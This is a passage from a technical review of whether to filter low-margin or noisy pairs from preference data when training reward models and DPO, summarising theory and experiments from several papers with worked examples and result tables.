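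Ordinary reward-model training assumes a flip rate of zero. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training with the Bradley–Terry loss yields the Bradley–Terry model that best matches the label frequencies, whether or not the labels are correct. For a pair on its own, training fits the reward difference to $q$ instead of $p$. The easy pair's difference falls from 2.94 to 2.62 with 2% flips, and to 0.75 with 30%. A true tie stays at zero, but training weights it like a clean tie, as if it carried 0.25 instead of 0.040. With a flip rate above 50%, the model learns the wrong winner.

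A filter can thus help ordinary training by removing pairs with very high flip rates. Closeness alone is a weaker reason to remove a pair. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) analyses a reinforcement learning method that uses only the winner of each comparison. If every comparison has the same flip rate $e$, the average update is multiplied by $1-2e$. If errors cluster near ties and stay below 50%, the average label still favours the better outcome, and comparisons with large gaps keep almost their full weight. Noisy comparisons therefore have less effect on the average update, though they still add variance.

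### Margin and connectivity

How much a pair teaches a reward model also depends on the other pairs in the dataset. Pukdee and colleagues tie a reward model's accuracy to two properties, margin and connectivity. The margin here is the true reward difference between two responses that the model must rank at test time. The model ranks them correctly if its estimate of that difference is off by less than the difference itself, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is wide.

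Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons settle the questions that come up at test time. Take two candidate reward functions, $f$ and $g$, and write $\Delta f$ and $\Delta g$ for the differences they assign to a pair. In its general form, connectivity is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}$$

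If some $f$ and $g$ agree on nearly all the training pairs but disagree on the test pairs, $\lambda$ is close to zero and the training data cannot show which of them is right. With high probability, accuracy is then at least

$$\sup_{k>0}\left[\Pr\big(|\Delta r^*| \ge k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\lambda}\right]$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward and $C$ shrinks as the number of training pairs grows. The first term is the share of test pairs with a margin of at least $k$, and the second is a penalty for estimation error.

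The two-feature example shows how a filter can affect connectivity. Suppose half the training pairs have $z = (1,1)$, a margin of 2, and half have $z = (3,-3)$, a margin of zero. For a linear reward and test pairs that vary equally in every direction, connectivity is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of the average $zz^\top$, which measures how much the training pairs vary in the direction they cover least. Here the eigenvalues are 1 and 9.

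A filter that requires a margin of at least 1 removes every $(3,-3)$ pair and changes the eigenvalues to 2 and 0, so connectivity drops to zero. Weights of (0, 2) then fit the remaining data exactly as well as the true weights of (1, 1), but they rank the wrong response higher on a test pair with a difference of $(3,-2)$.

Removing pairs like $(0.1,-0.1)$ would do little damage, and it can even raise connectivity, which is an average over the remaining pairs. A margin filter that ignores the labels cannot widen the margins at test time. But a filter that checks labels against a reward model changes what the trained model learns. If people prefer a response 70% of the time and the filter drops every contrary label, that response wins all the remaining comparisons.

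Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on synthetic data with 16 items. Spacing the rewards evenly, without changing their order, improved accuracy when training data was scarce, especially on the closest test pairs, but the advantage shrank as the amount of data increased. They then varied which responses appeared in the comparisons. Connectivity was 3.28 when they drew the rejected responses uniformly, 0.033 when they drew almost entirely from the lowest-scoring ones, and 0.006 when they drew from the highest-scoring ones. Accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

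On real data, they trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts. A Skywork reward model supplied the correct answers. The four datasets include PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, and SHP, which comes from Reddit votes.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
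| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins and still beats both safety-heavy datasets, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH despite lower connectivity, contrary to the theory. The datasets also differ in subject and label quality, so four rows are not enough to isolate the effect of connectivity.

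Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar's *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) studies a setting closer to filtering. Developers often sample $N$ responses to a prompt and pair the best with either the worst or another chosen at random, as LLM-jp-4's developers did with four responses. A larger $N$ widens the margins that the reward model learns but leaves middling responses with few comparisons, which reduces connectivity.

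On synthetic data, a large $N$ was better when pairs were scarce. From 8,192 pairs upward, $N = 2$ matched or beat the larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it beat $N = 8$ by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N = 16$ gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N = 2$. The small $N$ caught up as the data grew but never did better, so it remains unproven that losing connectivity does harm on real prompts. Filtering has a further disadvantage because, unlike best-of-$N$ sampling, it widens the gaps by shrinking the dataset.

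Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) make the theoretical case for clear preferences in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. They study regret, the reward lost by choosing the response that the reward model ranks first instead of the one that is truly best. If the model's squared error is $E$, their bound on regret is proportional to $E^{1/3}$ in general and to $E^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$ when close calls are rare, where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as preferences become clearer. For an error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 0.22 to 0.01 as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

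But $\alpha$ describes the prompts on which the model has to choose, and removing close pairs from the training data doesn't make those prompts easier. The full guarantee also requires enough comparisons between the different responses, and a filter can violate that condition.

Luo and colleagues support the theory with a simulation in which they altered between 10% and 80% of the pairs, replacing each pair's true preference probability with a random value between 40% and 60%. Regret rose with the share of altered pairs, and they suggest that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. However, the new probabilities did not depend on the rewards, so many of the altered pairs had a large real difference in reward. The simulation therefore measures the harm from almost random labels and has little bearing on pairs that are truly close.

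### What an even split can hide

Human raters can produce the same pattern by not looking closely. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models the log-odds of choosing A over B as

$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward difference that a rater would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention the rater gives to the comparison, and $\eta$ is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a preference for the response on the left. Without such a bias, an even split can mean that the responses are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference.

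Let $\Delta = 3$ for the two maths solutions that differ by one wrong sign. Attentive raters, with $\beta = 1$, pick the correct solution 95% of the time. Inattentive raters, with $\beta = 0.1$, pick it 57% of the time, as attentive raters would if $\Delta$ were 0.3. More votes from the same raters give a better estimate of $\beta\Delta$ but cannot separate $\beta$ from $\Delta$. Even if $\beta$ is known, the Fisher information about $\Delta$ per vote is $\beta^2 q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability of choosing A, so inattentive votes provide a hundredth as much information as the same number of attentive votes with the same split. By Xing's lower bound, identifying the better solution with at most a 5% chance of error would take at least 37 inattentive votes.

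Uneven attention can also mislead a reward model even when most raters prefer the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Raters barely pay attention to comparisons involving A, so A beats B and C only 60% of the time each, while B beats C 88% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank B first. A filter that drops pairs closer than 70–30 makes the problem worse because it removes every comparison involving A.

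Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two language models. No single set of scores for the 32 models could account for the votes, even allowing for sampling noise ($p = 0.008$). The misfit was small, at 0.0034 bits per vote, and pooling different prompts and voters could also have caused it.

Response times might help distinguish the two kinds of even split. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while each response time carried more (0.035 bits). People took 2.2 seconds on average for ties and 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. But the bars were in plain view, whereas a rater who overlooks a wrong sign halfway down a page may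 decide as quickly as one who has checked every line of an easy answer.

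## Evidence for dropping low-margin pairs

The argument for a margin filter has three premises:

1. Labels on pairs with margins near zero are unreliable.
2. Unreliable labels make the trained model worse.
3. The filter removes more harm than information.

The evidence for the first two is fairly strong. The third is harder to test because most experiments remove near ties and reversed pairs together.

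### How reliable the labels are

Human preference labels are noisy. Wang and colleagues, who trained the ten HH reward models, cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. The noise is worst at low margins. GPT-4's labels matched nearly all the HH labels at the top of the margin range, but little more than half near a margin of zero.

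Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, sorted 512 HH training pairs by the absolute margin a single reward model gave them, split them into fifths, and had GPT-4 compare each pair 12 times. GPT-4 agreed with the HH label 83% of the time in the fifth with the widest margins and less than half the time in the fifth with the narrowest.

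The repeated verdicts also suggest that many narrow-margin pairs aren't ties. On about 60% of pairs in the narrowest fifth, GPT-4 picked the same response at least 10 times out of 12, which coin flips would do on only 4% of pairs. Either GPT-4 detected differences that the reward model missed, or it was consistently biased, for example toward longer answers.

The first premise therefore holds for HH, where labels on pairs with near-zero margins are little better than random. But true ties also produce random labels, so justifying filtering requires evidence that such labels do harm.

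### Training on a tenth of HH at a time

Wang and colleagues tested for that damage directly. They set aside 10% of HH's roughly 170,000 comparisons for validation, sorted the rest by average margin, and split them into ten equal groups. They then trained a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model from scratch on each group.

| Group, by average margin | Accuracy on the validation pairs |
|---|---|
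| Lowest 20% | Worse than guessing |
| 20% to 40% | About 50% |
| 40% to 90% | Well above 50% |
| Top 10% | Well above 50%, but not the best |

When the team reversed the labels in the lowest two groups and retrained, accuracy rose substantially. These pairs were useful comparisons with the winner and loser swapped, so deleting them would have discarded information that reversing the labels could recover.

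The sorting itself guarantees part of the result. The lowest groups contain the labels that contradict the pattern the ten models learned from the whole dataset, and most validation pairs follow that pattern. A minority of crowdworkers with consistently different tastes would produce the same accuracies as crowdworkers who misread the prompt, so the accuracies alone don't show that these labels are mistakes.

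A margin filter targets the groups between 20% and 40%, which have margins around zero. Reward models trained only on these groups did about as well as guessing on the validation pairs. But training on these pairs alone is a harsh test, because ties can't show which qualities are good. A reward model trained only on ties would score about 50%, even if adding them to clear pairs would improve it.

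The tenth of pairs with the widest margins caused a different problem. Training loss quickly fell to almost zero while validation loss rose, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Label smoothing helped a great deal. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\alpha$ instead of 1, so the loss is lowest when the two scores differ by $\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, or about 2.2 for $\alpha = 0.1$, and rises if they move further apart.

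The reward models that Wang and colleagues recommend don't discard anything. They compared ordinary training with four treatments:

- reversing the suspect labels
- adding a margin term to the loss that demands a bigger score difference where the ten models found a strong preference
- doing both
- smoothing the suspect labels and adding the margin term

The results were tested on the original human labels, on GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and on the pairs where the two agree.

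On the original human labels, ordinary training and the margin term alone scored highest. On the other two tests, their accuracy fluctuated during training, while the three treatments that correct or soften labels were steadier. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training overfits to noise, but learning random mistakes in one set of pairs can't help a model predict random mistakes in another. If the lead on human labels is real, the ordinary model must have learned a systematic pattern in the crowdworkers' choices, possibly a shared bias or a taste that GPT-4 lacks.

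The corrected reward models also made reinforcement learning more stable. Without a drift penalty, the language model moved away from its starting point steadily when trained with corrected reward models, but quickly and erratically late in training with ordinary ones. GPT-4-Turbo clearly preferred the responses from all four treatments on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, but the improvement was smaller on 100 ordinary helpfulness prompts.

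### Adding errors on purpose

A more direct test of the second premise is to corrupt labels and measure the damage. In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) reversed a random 20% or 40% of the training labels in three datasets and trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on them. One of the datasets, Skywork-Reward, had gone through strict quality control.

| Training data and test | No added errors | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
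|---|---|---|---|
| HH, tested on HH | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| UltraFeedback, tested on UltraFeedback | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, tested on RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

Wrong labels clearly do harm, but the table probably overstates the harm per error from the labels that a margin filter removes. Random reversals are as common on easy pairs as on close ones, while natural mistakes are probably more common on close pairs. Reversing the label on the hyena pair trains a reward model to prefer a confident falsehood to a correct answer, while reversing it on the nearly identical "infuse" pair teaches the model almost nothing.

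### Filtering by absolute margin

Lin and colleagues give a mathematical reason to prefer wide margins. Suppose a reward model gives a pair the margin $\Delta$, and the chosen response should win with probability $p$. If many people labelled the pair, the average loss would be

$$-p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))$$

but most datasets have a single label, with a loss of $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. The two differ by $(1-p)\Delta$. For the average squared difference across a dataset, Lin and colleagues derive

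$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2]$$

They conclude that the error shrinks when winners are clear (a high average $p$) and similarly clear across pairs (a low variance).

The formula multiplies two averages as if $p$ and $\Delta$ were independent, although the paper defines $p$ as $\sigma(\Delta)$. Without the independence assumption, the squared error on a pair is $\Delta^2(1-\sigma(\Delta))^2$. This error is zero for a tie, 0.016 at a margin of 0.3, 0.078 at its peak near 1.3, and 0.020 at a margin of 3. By this measure, the closest pairs are among the least distorted. The derivation also assumes that every label names the likelier winner, so it doesn't cover reversed pairs.

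The experiments are stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model on HH, ranked the training pairs by absolute margin, and selected subsets ranging from the top 40% to the top 90%. They held the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs constant and trained on random subsets of the same sizes for comparison. GPT-4 compared the final language models' answers with the chosen responses in the HH test set. The table gives the win rate of the best subset of each kind.

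| Model and method | Full data | Best random subset | Best filtered subset | Share kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

Picking the best of several subsets inflates the win rates of both filtered and random subsets, but the filtered ones still lead by 6 to 11 points. With 512 test prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 2 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. These results are also among the most relevant to the third premise, because an absolute-margin filter removes near ties but keeps reversed pairs with large negative margins. The gains therefore can't come from removing the most obvious label errors.

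However, the reward models' accuracy at ranking HH test pairs was similar with filtered, random and full training data. Filtering did raise "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that the reward model gives to the labelled winner, but this can rise when a model becomes more confident without ranking more pairs correctly. For example, a reward model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly has a calibrated accuracy of 59% if it scores the two responses in every pair 1 point apart, and 68% if it scores them 3 points apart.

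Wider margins could also explain part of the reinforcement learning results. The formula for the best language model under a drift penalty includes the reward only as $r/\beta$, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty weight $\beta$. Unless a developer rescales the rewards, a reward model trained on filtered pairs will push the language model further from its starting point. A fair test would tune the penalty separately for each reward model.

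Performance generally peaked when filtering kept 50% to 60% of the pairs and declined when it kept fewer. Lin and colleagues attribute the decline to the reward model learning an oversimplified preference. When they kept the pairs with the smallest absolute margins instead, the reward models' accuracy fell below 50%.

### Filters based on disagreement among reward models

A developer can drop pairs on which several models disagree instead of relying on one margin. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) tests how well this disagreement predicts mistakes. A preference model takes two responses and outputs the probability that the first is better. The paper compares the average prediction of five such models, each trained on a separate set of prompts, with a reference label on 37,614 new pairs. Accuracy was 92.0% in the tenth of pairs with the least variance among the five predictions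 and fell steadily to 59.4% in the tenth with the most.

This seems to conflict with the pattern in HH, where the ten reward models' margins varied most on the clearest pairs. The difference probably comes from measuring probabilities instead of margins. Margins of 8 and 10 both correspond to a probability of almost 100%, while margins of −1 and 1, which are also 2 points apart, correspond to 27% and 73%. A disagreement filter should therefore convert margins into probabilities first, or it may discard pairs with obvious winners.

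Overall, variance predicted the models' errors moderately well. 67% of the time, a pair that the five models got wrong had a higher variance than one they got right, compared with 50% for guessing. But the experiment treats the reference labels as correct, so any disagreement with them counts as a model error. Dropping the high-variance pairs from a training set with those labels would remove hard pairs and ties, but no wrong labels.

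Reward models can disagree even when they share their training data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that were built on the same 2-billion-parameter network but scored RewardBench pairs differently. The paper attributes this to limited data and randomness in training. More data would presumably remove some of the disagreement, and with it the reason for dropping those pairs.

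Zhang and colleagues measured a different kind of instability by tracking how a reward model's loss on each HH pair changed over several passes through the data. They call a pair robust if its loss stays low, non-robust if its loss is high and the model usually ranks it wrongly, and ambiguous if its loss swings widely and the model's predictions are close to random. On inspection, the two responses in many ambiguous pairs were hard for people to tell apart too.

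They then trained reward models on each kind, used them for reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4 compare the results with reference answers. The table shows wins minus losses, in percentage points.

| Reward model's training data | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Robust pairs | +19.1 | +46.6 |
| Full dataset | +7.0 | +19.6 |
| Non-robust pairs | −9.7 | +14.0 |
| Ambiguous pairs | −22.1 | +5.3 |

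Reward models trained on ambiguous pairs did worse than those trained on non-robust pairs, even though the non-robust group should contain more reversed labels. This is some of the strongest evidence that unclear pairs are bad training data. But as in the experiment with tenths of HH, each reward model was trained on only one kind of pair, so the results don't show what ambiguous pairs add to a dataset of mostly robust pairs.

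Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a filter with two reward models that train together. In each batch, each model picks the pairs on which its own loss is lowest, usually 80% of the batch, and the other model trains on them. This is meant to avoid confirmation bias, in which a model that selects its own training data keeps the pairs that fit its mistakes. Both models also train on pairs in order from the widest margin to the narrowest.

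| Training on HH with no added errors | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.5% |
| One model selects its own pairs | 71.2% |
| Easy-to-hard order, no filtering | 73.7% |
| Two models select for each other, no ordering | 75.1% |
| Two models select for each other, with ordering | 77.6% |

Ordering the pairs without dropping any accounts for 7 of the 11 points gained. Self-selection scored lower than ordering alone, so it matters a lot which model does the filtering. Averaging two independently trained models gave 68.8%, which suggests that exchanging pairs helps more than adding a second model.

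To check what the method flags, the team reversed 40% of the labels and looked at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of these, 83% had reversed labels, compared with 78% for an ordinary reward model. About one in six flagged pairs therefore had its original label. That share would probably be higher with natural errors, which are harder than artificial ones to distinguish from close calls.

### Shrinkage and inflation in DPO

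Deng and colleagues argue that, in DPO, errors make a model underestimate the strength of preferences. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, as in the Fisher information example, and that the labeler acts on the true margin plus an error $\zeta$ that is independent of the responses.

Suppose the true margin is 3 and the error $\zeta$ is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The better response then wins 99.3% or 73.1% of the time, which averages to 86.2%. Without errors it would win 95.3% of the time. Fitting a model to the observed 86.2% gives a margin of only 1.8. The errors average to zero, but they still lower the average win probability because the logistic curve flattens toward the top. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage because it pulls the learned weights toward zero.

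Selecting pairs with wide observed margins has the opposite effect. Suppose half the pairs have a true margin of 1 and half have 3, with the same errors. The observed margins are then −1, 1, 3 and 5. A filter with a threshold of 2 keeps the pairs observed at 3 and 5, whose true margins are 1 and 3, so $\zeta$ is +2 for every pair it keeps. Training on these pairs inflates the weights, and Deng and colleagues argue that this inflation can offset the shrinkage.

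This argument mostly concerns the size of the rewards, and much less their order. If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the model still ranks all responses as before, and a developer could compensate by lowering $\beta$. Deng and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 did reduce the amount of data needed, with 3,000 selected pairs doing about as well as a full dataset 20 times larger. But the lower setting also risks overshooting. Two models trained with it on 6,000 high-margin UltraFeedback pairs sometimes produced repeated or chaotic text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points.

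Their selection rule combines an external margin from a Skywork reward model with an implicit margin from a small DPO-trained model. It converts each margin $m_i$ into a number between 0 and 1,

$$P_i = \frac{\min(\max(m_i, L), U) - L}{U - L}$$

where $L$ is −2 and $U$ is close to the highest margin in the dataset. It then combines the two:

$$P = \frac{P_1P_2}{P_1P_2 + (1-P_1)(1-P_2)}$$

If $U$ is 6, a pair with two margins of 4 scores 0.90. If one of those margins is −1 instead, the score falls to 0.30. A pair with two margins of zero scores only 0.10, although neither margin is evidence that its label is wrong. The scores are therefore useful for ranking pairs but aren't real probabilities.

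### Near-zero pairs compared with negative ones

Deng and colleagues' main experiment separates near ties from pairs with strongly negative margins, which most other work groups together. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time. The near ties are a random sample of pairs with margins between −1 and 1. GPT-4 judged the answers, using 400 test prompts each for TL;DR and HH and the 805 AlpacaEval prompts for UltraFeedback. Win rates in the UltraFeedback column are so high because the answers are compared with those of an older, weaker model than the one AlpacaEval 2 uses.

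| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| Highest external margins | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| External margins near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| Most negative external margins | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| Highest implicit margins | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit margins near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
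| Highest combined scores | 83.25% | 90.25% | 91.68% |
| Full dataset | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Training on near-zero pairs gave worse results than training on random pairs in all six comparisons, but only by 3 to 10 points, and three of the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Training on the most negative pairs gave results 15 to 57 points worse than random pairs. On UltraFeedback, using pairs with external margins near zero instead of random pairs lowered performance by about 10 points, while using the most negative pairs lowered it by 57. Most of the harm from low signed margins therefore comes from pairs well below zero.

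Selecting pairs for high margins from a single source was also unreliable. On TL;DR, training on the pairs with the highest implicit margins worked much worse than training on random pairs, and worse than training on pairs with implicit margins near zero. On HH, training on the pairs with the highest external margins worked no better than training on random pairs. Selecting pairs by the combined score avoided both problems.

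On TL;DR and UltraFeedback, a random subset is a fairer baseline than the full dataset, because training on less data helped regardless of which pairs remained. Training on 2,000 random pairs beat training on all 92,858 by almost 10 points on TL;DR, and it also did slightly better than training on the full dataset on UltraFeedback. On HH, the full dataset did as well as the best selected subset.

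Larger models gave more conventional results on AlpacaEval 2. For 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on UltraFeedback or a variant with the model's own responses, the full dataset always beat 6,000 random pairs. But the 6,000 pairs with the highest combined scores beat the full dataset in all four settings, by 1.4 to 4.1 points in length-controlled win rate. The gain from 6,000 pairs was 8.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 6.5 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, but only 0.2 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

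Selection also helped when developers had already built the pairs to have wide margins. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO in which the model generated five responses per prompt and a reward model helped pick the pair with the widest gap. Keeping only a quarter of each round's 20,000 pairs raised the final length-controlled win rate from 29.0% to 32.3% for one model and from 44.5% to 48.5% for another. The team attributes the gains to removing ambiguous pairs, many of which had poor prompts.

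Because all these selected subsets exclude negative pairs as well as near ties, they don't show how much each exclusion contributes. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, come closer to isolating the near ties. They use the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities as the margin, without a reference model. Their filter first removes pairs whose margin is negative before preference training and falls further after it. Then it randomly drops pairs whose margin is still small. (The printed formula for the chance of keeping a pair is highest for small margins, so it presumably gives the chance of removal.)

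Ru and colleagues tested the removal of small-margin pairs on its own by holding the first filtering step fixed and varying the second, which removes those pairs. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HH, the length-controlled win rate rose until the two steps together had removed about 10% of the pairs, then fell. They think the stricter settings discarded informative pairs.

Removing 6% of the pairs produced small gains, raising the length-controlled win rates of four models by 2.1 to 3.7 points. When each training batch already contained a deliberate mix of margins, the same filter added between 0 and 1.6 points. The raw win rates had standard errors of about 1.75 points, so some of these gains could be noise.

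The share of pairs worth dropping therefore ranges from a tenth in this experiment to nine-tenths in Deng and colleagues' work, with Lin and colleagues' figure in between. The datasets, models and margins all differ, so none of these figures is a safe default.

### Difficulty when the margins are accurate

With real data, a small margin can mean that the two responses are similar in quality, the label is wrong or the scorer is inaccurate. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues remove much of this uncertainty by treating a reward model as an oracle whose scores are correct. They tested training on easy pairs, which have large reward gaps, and on hard pairs, which have small ones. They did this for reward models, DPO, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt against each other.

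Easier pairs consistently gave better results, especially for smaller models. The advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. The easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset with a fifth of the training compute.

If the oracle also decides which response counts as chosen, every label in such an experiment is correct, so the advantage of easy pairs must come from something else, probably their higher Fisher information. This supports filtering to save compute, even with perfect labels. It is weaker evidence that close pairs do harm, because a fifth of the pairs could match the full dataset even if the other four-fifths were only redundant.

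Two other DPO experiments also support filtering. Pang and colleagues got higher win rates from 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs with wide rating gaps than from 5,000 with narrow ones. Gao and colleagues dropped pairs with a high validation loss and got better results than with the full dataset.

### Filters and judges with the same tastes

GPT-4 or a related model judged the comparisons behind most of the win rates above. If a filter keeps the pairs whose labels match those such a judge would give, training on them moves the language model toward the judge's preferences, including its biases. The win rate would then rise even if people didn't like the answers any better.

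This concern applies most to UltraFeedback, because GPT-4 also produced its ratings. It applies less to the HH experiments, where people labeled the pairs and the margins were computed with a reward model trained on those labels. But Lin and colleagues also found that GPT-4's choices matched the labels much more often on wide-margin pairs. Filtering by margin therefore makes the training data more like GPT-4's choices, even though the filter doesn't use GPT-4.

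Tests against human labels avoid this problem, but their results for HH are mixed. Wang and colleagues' ordinary reward model beat the corrected ones on the original labels. Lin and colleagues found about the same accuracy with and without filtering. Zhang and colleagues' two-model method raised accuracy from 68.1% to 72.4%, but it combines filtering with an easy-to-hard training order, and they don't report how much each contributed on this test.

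The oracle experiments avoid the objection in a different way. The oracle defines which answers are good, so a filter with the same preferences is correct by definition. A developer who wants to satisfy people has no guarantee that the filter's preferences match theirs.

The most direct way to check a filter is to ask people whether they agree with its decisions. Liu and colleagues did this for the Skywork data, using a filter that kept labels two reward models supported and reversed labels they contradicted. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of its reversals. When a single 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model made the decisions, the figures were 69% and 57%. Dropping every pair that model contradicted would therefore have discarded many labels that people supported. Deng and colleagues took their external margins from a version of the same model, which may be one reason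 those margins did no better than random selection on HH.

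## Evidence for choosing small-margin pairs, and why results conflict

Qi and colleagues recommend training on many of the pairs that a margin filter would discard. They rank a dataset by implicit margin and keep the lowest tenth. They justify this choice by the gradient, the change a pair makes to the model's weights in one training step.

### What a large gradient means

For a pair with implicit margin $m$, the gradient of the DPO loss is

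$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the pair's weight, which is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.5 at a margin of zero. Qi and colleagues conclude that pairs with margins near zero give the strongest learning signal.

But the weight keeps growing as the margin falls below zero, reaching 0.73 at a margin of −1 and 0.95 at −3. Qi and colleagues' argument excludes negative margins because it assumes clean labels, but their ranking puts them first. Pairs with reversed labels therefore rank at the top when the scoring model gives the rejected response the higher score.

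The argument also confuses two models. At the first step of DPO, every pair has a margin of zero in the model being trained, and therefore a weight of 0.5. The margins used for the ranking come from another model that has already finished preference training. They predict large gradients later in the new model's training only if the same pairs are hard for both models. The formula also has a second factor, $\nabla_\theta m$, which is close to zero when the two responses are nearly identical, as is the feature difference in the Fisher information.

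Even a large gradient can be useless. Call the responses A and B, let $m$ be A's implicit reward minus B's, and suppose labelers choose A with probability $p$. The gradient averaged over their labels is

$$-\big(p-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla_\theta m$$

When the model gives a true tie a margin of $m = 0$, each label has a weight of 0.5, but half of the labels favor each response, so the average is zero. At the same margin, a pair that A should win 95% of the time has an average weight of 0.45 toward A. If the model wrongly gives the tie a margin of 1, the labels pull the margin back toward zero with an average weight of 0.23, so ties can still correct a mistaken model.

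Most datasets have only one label per pair, so random labels can cancel out only across many similar pairs. If there are few similar pairs, or the model trains on the same ones many times, it may memorise the random labels.

### Gains and losses from the lowest tenth

The experiments are better than the argument for them. Qi and colleagues computed margins with a public 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with several rounds of DPO, using its supervised fine-tuned version as the reference. They then trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward models on the selected pairs. The datasets include RLHFlow, which has about 100,000 automatically labelled pairs. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

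| Training data | Lowest tenth by margin | Random tenth | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.56% | 68.82% | 70.08% |
| Skywork | 75.88% | 71.89% | 78.12% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.27% | 70.18% | 73.91% |
| RLHFlow | 75.24% | 73.92% | 75.62% |
| HH | 70.52% | 67.98% | 71.08% |

The selected pairs beat random pairs on every dataset, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but beat the full data only on SHP. Qi and colleagues report that their subset beats the full data in over 67.5% of cases. Their reward-model results give four skill-area scores and a total for each of the first four datasets, and the subset wins on 11 of these 20 scores. On RLHFlow, a method that picks text that is hard to compress and ignores the preferences scored 76.14%, higher than both the subset and the full data.

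The totals combine large gains and large losses. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.50% with the full data to 61.38% with the selected tenth. Most of that loss comes from using less data, since a random tenth gave 63.39%. Selected pairs did slightly worse than random pairs on Skywork and much worse on RLHFlow, where accuracy was 69.85% with selected pairs, 75.58% with random pairs and 77.23% with the full data.

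The gains are largest on Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench where the worse response often looks attractive. Training on the selected Skywork pairs gave a score of 77.85% there, compared with 64.25% for random pairs and 68.85% for the full data. A plausible explanation is that many low-margin pairs have correct labels that conflict with a superficial bias in the scoring model, and that training on them reduces this bias in the reward model.

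Length is an obvious candidate for such a preference. Rejected responses in the Skywork data are on average 280 tokens longer than chosen ones, and the gap is only slightly larger in the selected tenth, at 308 tokens. Choosing the longest pairs gave 73.02% accuracy, achieving about a quarter of the method's gain over random selection. Dividing the implicit rewards by length before ranking lowered accuracy from 75.88% to 74.16%. So length may explain part of the gain, but not most of it.

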